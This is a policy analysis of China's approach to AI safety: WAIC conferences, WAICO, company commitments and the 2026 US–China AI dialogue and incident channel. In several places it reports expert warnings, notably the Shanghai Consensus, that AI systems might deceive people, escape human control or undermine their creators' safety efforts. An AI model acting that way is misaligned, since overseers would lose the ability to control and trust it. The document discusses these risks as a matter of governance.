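Including more countries would not make AI safer by itself. It would help if capacity building taught governments to test imported systems, investigate accidents and take dangerous services offline. They could use those skills against ordinary failures now and more severe ones later. But WAICO could spend its whole budget on data centres, training courses and access to models without teaching any of these skills. Guo's emphasis on sharing AI's opportunities and benefits suggests that development will come first, and members who join for access may be reluctant to accept rules that slow development.

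If critics are right that WAICO will spread Chinese standards, the effect on safety would be mixed. Because *anquan* covers political content too, a country that adopted Chinese tests might import censorship requirements along with useful checks on cyberattacks or loss of control. Separate standards would also make it harder for China and Western countries to recognize each other's test results.

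WAICO could affect frontier risks most directly through China's own developers. China is the only publicly named signatory whose companies build models close to the frontier, and many of those models are free to download. Other members that rely on them have good reason to ask what tests the developers ran and what weaknesses they found. Without amending the agreement, the Council could set up a subsidiary body to collect that information. Even if all 38 founding members ratified and voted, 26 votes would be enough to create it.

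## What Concordia read into the conference about safety cooperation

Concordia AI found little new about safety in senior officials' remarks at the 2025 conference. It learned more from the rest of the programme, where several experts with close government ties described dangers that the official texts left out.

### The premier and the ministers

Premier Li Qiang attended for the second year in a row, which Concordia took as a sign that the conference still had high-level backing. In the published summary of his remarks, Li acknowledged that AI's risks were "drawing widespread attention", asked for more agreement on how to balance development and safety, and argued that humanity should always control AI. Concordia thought these messages were very similar to his speech the year before. Li had called human control over AI a red line even earlier, at the World Economic Forum in January 2024,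 according to Concordia AI's *2024 in Review*.

The repetition had some value, because Li could have dropped safety from his speech. The Carnegie Endowment observed in June 2025 that China had increasingly treated AI as an engine of economic growth since DeepSeek-R1's success that January.

Concordia concluded that the ministerial meeting, attended by China and more than 30 other countries and international organizations, was mainly about cooperation among developing countries. Science minister Yin Hejun named technological monopolies and the AI divide among the major challenges, and Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu also spoke about closing the divide. The meeting produced no immediate results. Risk prevention was on the agenda, but the official account did not emphasize it. The previous year's roundtable had discussed "AI safety bottom lines", so safety had, if anything, become less prominent.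 Ministers may have said more about it than the organizers published.

### The first plenary on safety

The conference had two plenary sessions besides its main forum. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a coalition of leading Chinese institutions, organized the plenary on "Development and Safety". CnAISDA first appeared in public at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Concordia noted that the session was the first main forum or plenary at the conference to focus explicitly on safety.

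Part of the change was in the title. One of the three main forums in 2024 was already on global AI governance, and Concordia found that the 2025 main forum gave safety and governance substantial emphasis "as with WAIC 2024". Concordia counted 16 safety forums in 2025, only one more than in 2024, and the count doesn't cover attendance or how much of each forum was about severe risks.

Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at China's economic planning agency, made a more substantial remark. He told the plenary that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government", which Concordia identified as the first time an official had publicly confirmed this. Foreign safety institutes need to know whether a Chinese partner has state backing. They would also need to know whether CnAISDA can require tests or share the results, which government support alone doesn't establish.

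At the same session Yu Xiaohui, the head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Concordia considered the warning significant because the academy evaluates models, advises on policy and helps write standards. The academy followed through to some extent with an expanded safety benchmark that covers misuse in dangerous fields.

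### Zheng Nanning on self-improving AI

Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist and former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, argued in the main forum that AI was beginning to improve itself. Once it controlled its own training, he said, it would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He also warned that companies and countries rushing to deploy AI for a temporary advantage would probably weaken human oversight.

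Concordia paid attention to Zheng because of whom he had advised. In April 2025 he briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24 top officials. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* called the meeting the Politburo's first in seven years dedicated to AI development and safety. Zheng had not previously spoken in public about frontier safety. Concordia did not claim that he gave China's leaders the same warning in April, and there is no public evidence that he did. Only one slide of his Shanghai talk was about safety and governance, and the Politburo may have wanted his views on something else.

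### What the companies promised

Concordia described an updated set of voluntary company commitments as the plenary's most specific outcome. The first five, which include safety teams, safety testing and model transparency, are unchanged from December 2024. Under the sixth, which previously covered frontier safety research, companies now also commit to preventing risks "in frontier fields" and assessing how people might abuse AI in high-risk settings. The new version drops the earlier references to AI agents and robots and does not specify which frontier risks it covers.

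In a new seventh commitment, on international engagement, companies promise to take part in global dialogues on AI safety and exchange best practices in assessing and reducing risk. This is the clearest link between the commitments and international cooperation, but a company could satisfy it by attending a conference.

Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin joined the 17 original signatories. These five companies are better known for phones, network equipment and cybersecurity than for frontier models. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an AI Frontiers article by Karson Elmgren, Scott Singer and Oliver Guest, describes DeepSeek, which signed in 2024, as "conspicuously absent" from the second round. Concordia describes the newcomers as joining the original group and does not mention DeepSeek's absence. DeepSeek may have withdrawn or may not have signed again.

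### The Shanghai Consensus

The most explicit warning came from outside the official programme. Chinese and foreign scientists met in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July for the fourth International Dialogue on AI Safety and signed the Shanghai Consensus, a statement warning that future AI systems might deceive people and escape their control. It called for safety assurances from frontier developers, more research on AI that is safe by design, and verifiable global red lines for AI behaviour.

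The foreign signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. The Chinese signatories included the computer scientist Andrew Yao, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and a co-founder of the AI company StepFun. Concordia, whose chief executive also signed, saw a growing consensus among leading experts on how severe the extreme risks were. It also noted that earlier statements had placed the dangers largely in the future, while this one said some existing systems could already undermine their creators' safety efforts and were inclined to do so.

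People who accept invitations to a safety dialogue are likely to be worried about safety already, so the statement is weak evidence about Chinese experts in general. Concordia AI's later *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had acknowledged the risk of losing control of highly advanced AI, but considered it unlikely in the near term and ranked it a medium-to-low priority.

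### Experts first, then Xi

In July 2025, the experts went well beyond the official texts. Yu and Zheng spoke of weapons and loss of control, which the Action Plan leaves out. During his visit, Hinton met two senior officials, Shanghai's party secretary Chen Jining and Vice Science Minister Long Teng. Concordia thought he had probably raised loss of control with them, but the official accounts did not specify which risks they discussed. The government was evidently willing to have such warnings aired prominently, but it had not yet adopted them.

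President Xi Jinping went further at the 2026 conference. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, wrote in DigiChina's forum that his speech contained his first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote that Chinese leaders had usually left safety to the end or mentioned it briefly, but Xi gave AI's "inherent and secondary" risks a prominent place and called for an early warning system.

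Concordia AI put Xi's speech in the headline of its July 2026 special edition on safety news from the conference. In September, the headline of another issue reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI and biology as risks. Official language had moved much closer to what the experts were saying a year earlier, but other events, including rapid progress in AI models, may explain the change better than anything said in Shanghai.

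### Is the concern real?

Self-interest is the best reason to believe that it is. The Carnegie Endowment argued in May 2026 that frontier models had already found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon have comparable abilities and be just as easy to misuse. A government preoccupied with stability doesn't need foreign persuasion to worry about that. Lu explains the timing similarly, saying that officials saw the dangers of the underlying models as distant when Chinese models lagged, and became more proactive as those models approached the frontier.

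Others see the concern spreading beyond government. CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, cited recent public remarks on artificial general intelligence by Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai. Both stressed safety evaluation and responsible deployment. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, drew on official statements including Xi's 2026 speech. The domestic standards work is better evidence than any of these speeches, because Chinese technical committees wrote about loss of control in documents for Chinese companies, where there was little to gain diplomatically.

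Sceptics make their strongest case when they grant that some of this concern is sincere. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, predicted before the May 2026 summit that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. His *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. According to the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026), his core argument is that fear of falling further behind the United States drives China's AI priorities more than the danger of non-state actors with powerful models. On this view, Chinese officials could believe everything in the Shanghai Consensus and still refuse any limit that might preserve an American lead.

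China's response to calls for a slowdown fits his argument. In September 2026 its foreign ministry said that American warnings about rapid AI development would only disrupt global governance, according to BriefTea's *China rejects US calls to slow down its AI development*, a summary of a Guardian report. The research group Omdia thought Beijing saw the warnings as an attempt to secure an American advantage. But a country that is behind in AI has reason to distrust a slowdown proposed by the leading country, even if it takes the danger seriously.

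Arcesati suggested that official talk of "control" may be partly political. In Chinese policy the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She could not tell from Xi's speech whether China's leaders were concerned about alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, although she thought his distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks might reflect worry about safety flaws in the design of models. She suggested watching whether the speech led to more technical safety research or to tighter control of the industry. Johanna Costigan, also writing for DigiChina, thought Beijing's promises were aimed mainly at the developing world and doubted that China would put those promises ahead of its political preferences. Lu herself left open whether the new emphasis was "strategic or opportunistic", and noted that China still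 imposed only modest requirements on the underlying models.

Diplomacy alone doesn't explain the domestic standards well, so at least some of China's concern about safety is probably real. It is much less clear that this concern will lead to cooperation. A government that fears losing control of AI might test its own models more strictly and still not share the results with foreigners. The case for cooperation would be more convincing if China made a sacrifice for it, such as letting outsiders check its tests or delaying a model because of another country's warning.

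### The talks with the United States

Any such arrangement would also need a willing partner. At the Security Council in September 2025, Kratsios rejected centralized global governance of AI by international bodies, which left room for direct talks. The following month Xi told President Donald Trump that their countries had good prospects for cooperation in AI and other fields. The American side did not acknowledge discussing AI, but Concordia AI thought Xi's remark might show Chinese interest in resuming an official dialogue last held in May 2024.

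Later events supported this reading. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* called the restart a milestone, because the 2024 dialogue had led to an agreement on human control over nuclear weapons and the two governments had not formally discussed AI risks since. It also said the agenda and format were unclear. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors, while China's ambassador had hinted at a broader conversation about safety.

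The Chinese experts Concordia quoted had fairly modest hopes for cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping cooperation framework "unrealistic" and preferred narrow projects, such as technical exchanges on safety tests and a way to communicate about incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted China and the United States to exchange testing methods and incident reports, but said China would not be "folded passively" into rules the United States had defined alone. Her condition would apply to the mutual recognition of test results that the Action Plan encourages.

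American specialists also saw limited room for cooperation. In a survey for ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, experts on US–China relations gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk and using new models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. Participants in unofficial expert dialogues were more optimistic on nearly every topic.

Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks of the May summit. On 20 September he proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The talks left out American controls on chip exports. Xinhua described the exchanges as candid and constructive in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026).

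Six days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. This is the nearest the two countries have come to the emergency response and threat sharing in the Action Plan, although their agreement is bilateral and the plan treats the UN as the main channel. The White House also announced a regular dialogue, with a further exchange due in November. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action was very difficult because they valued AI for global competition.

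An incident channel commits the two countries to communicate, but it does not oblige either to test a model or hold one back, and officials would still have to decide what counts as an incident. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argued that leaders' support yields "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorize further steps. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), an announcement for a 23 November event, treated both the dialogue and the channel as still in progress.

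The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. But the news came from a television interview with Bessent, and Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.
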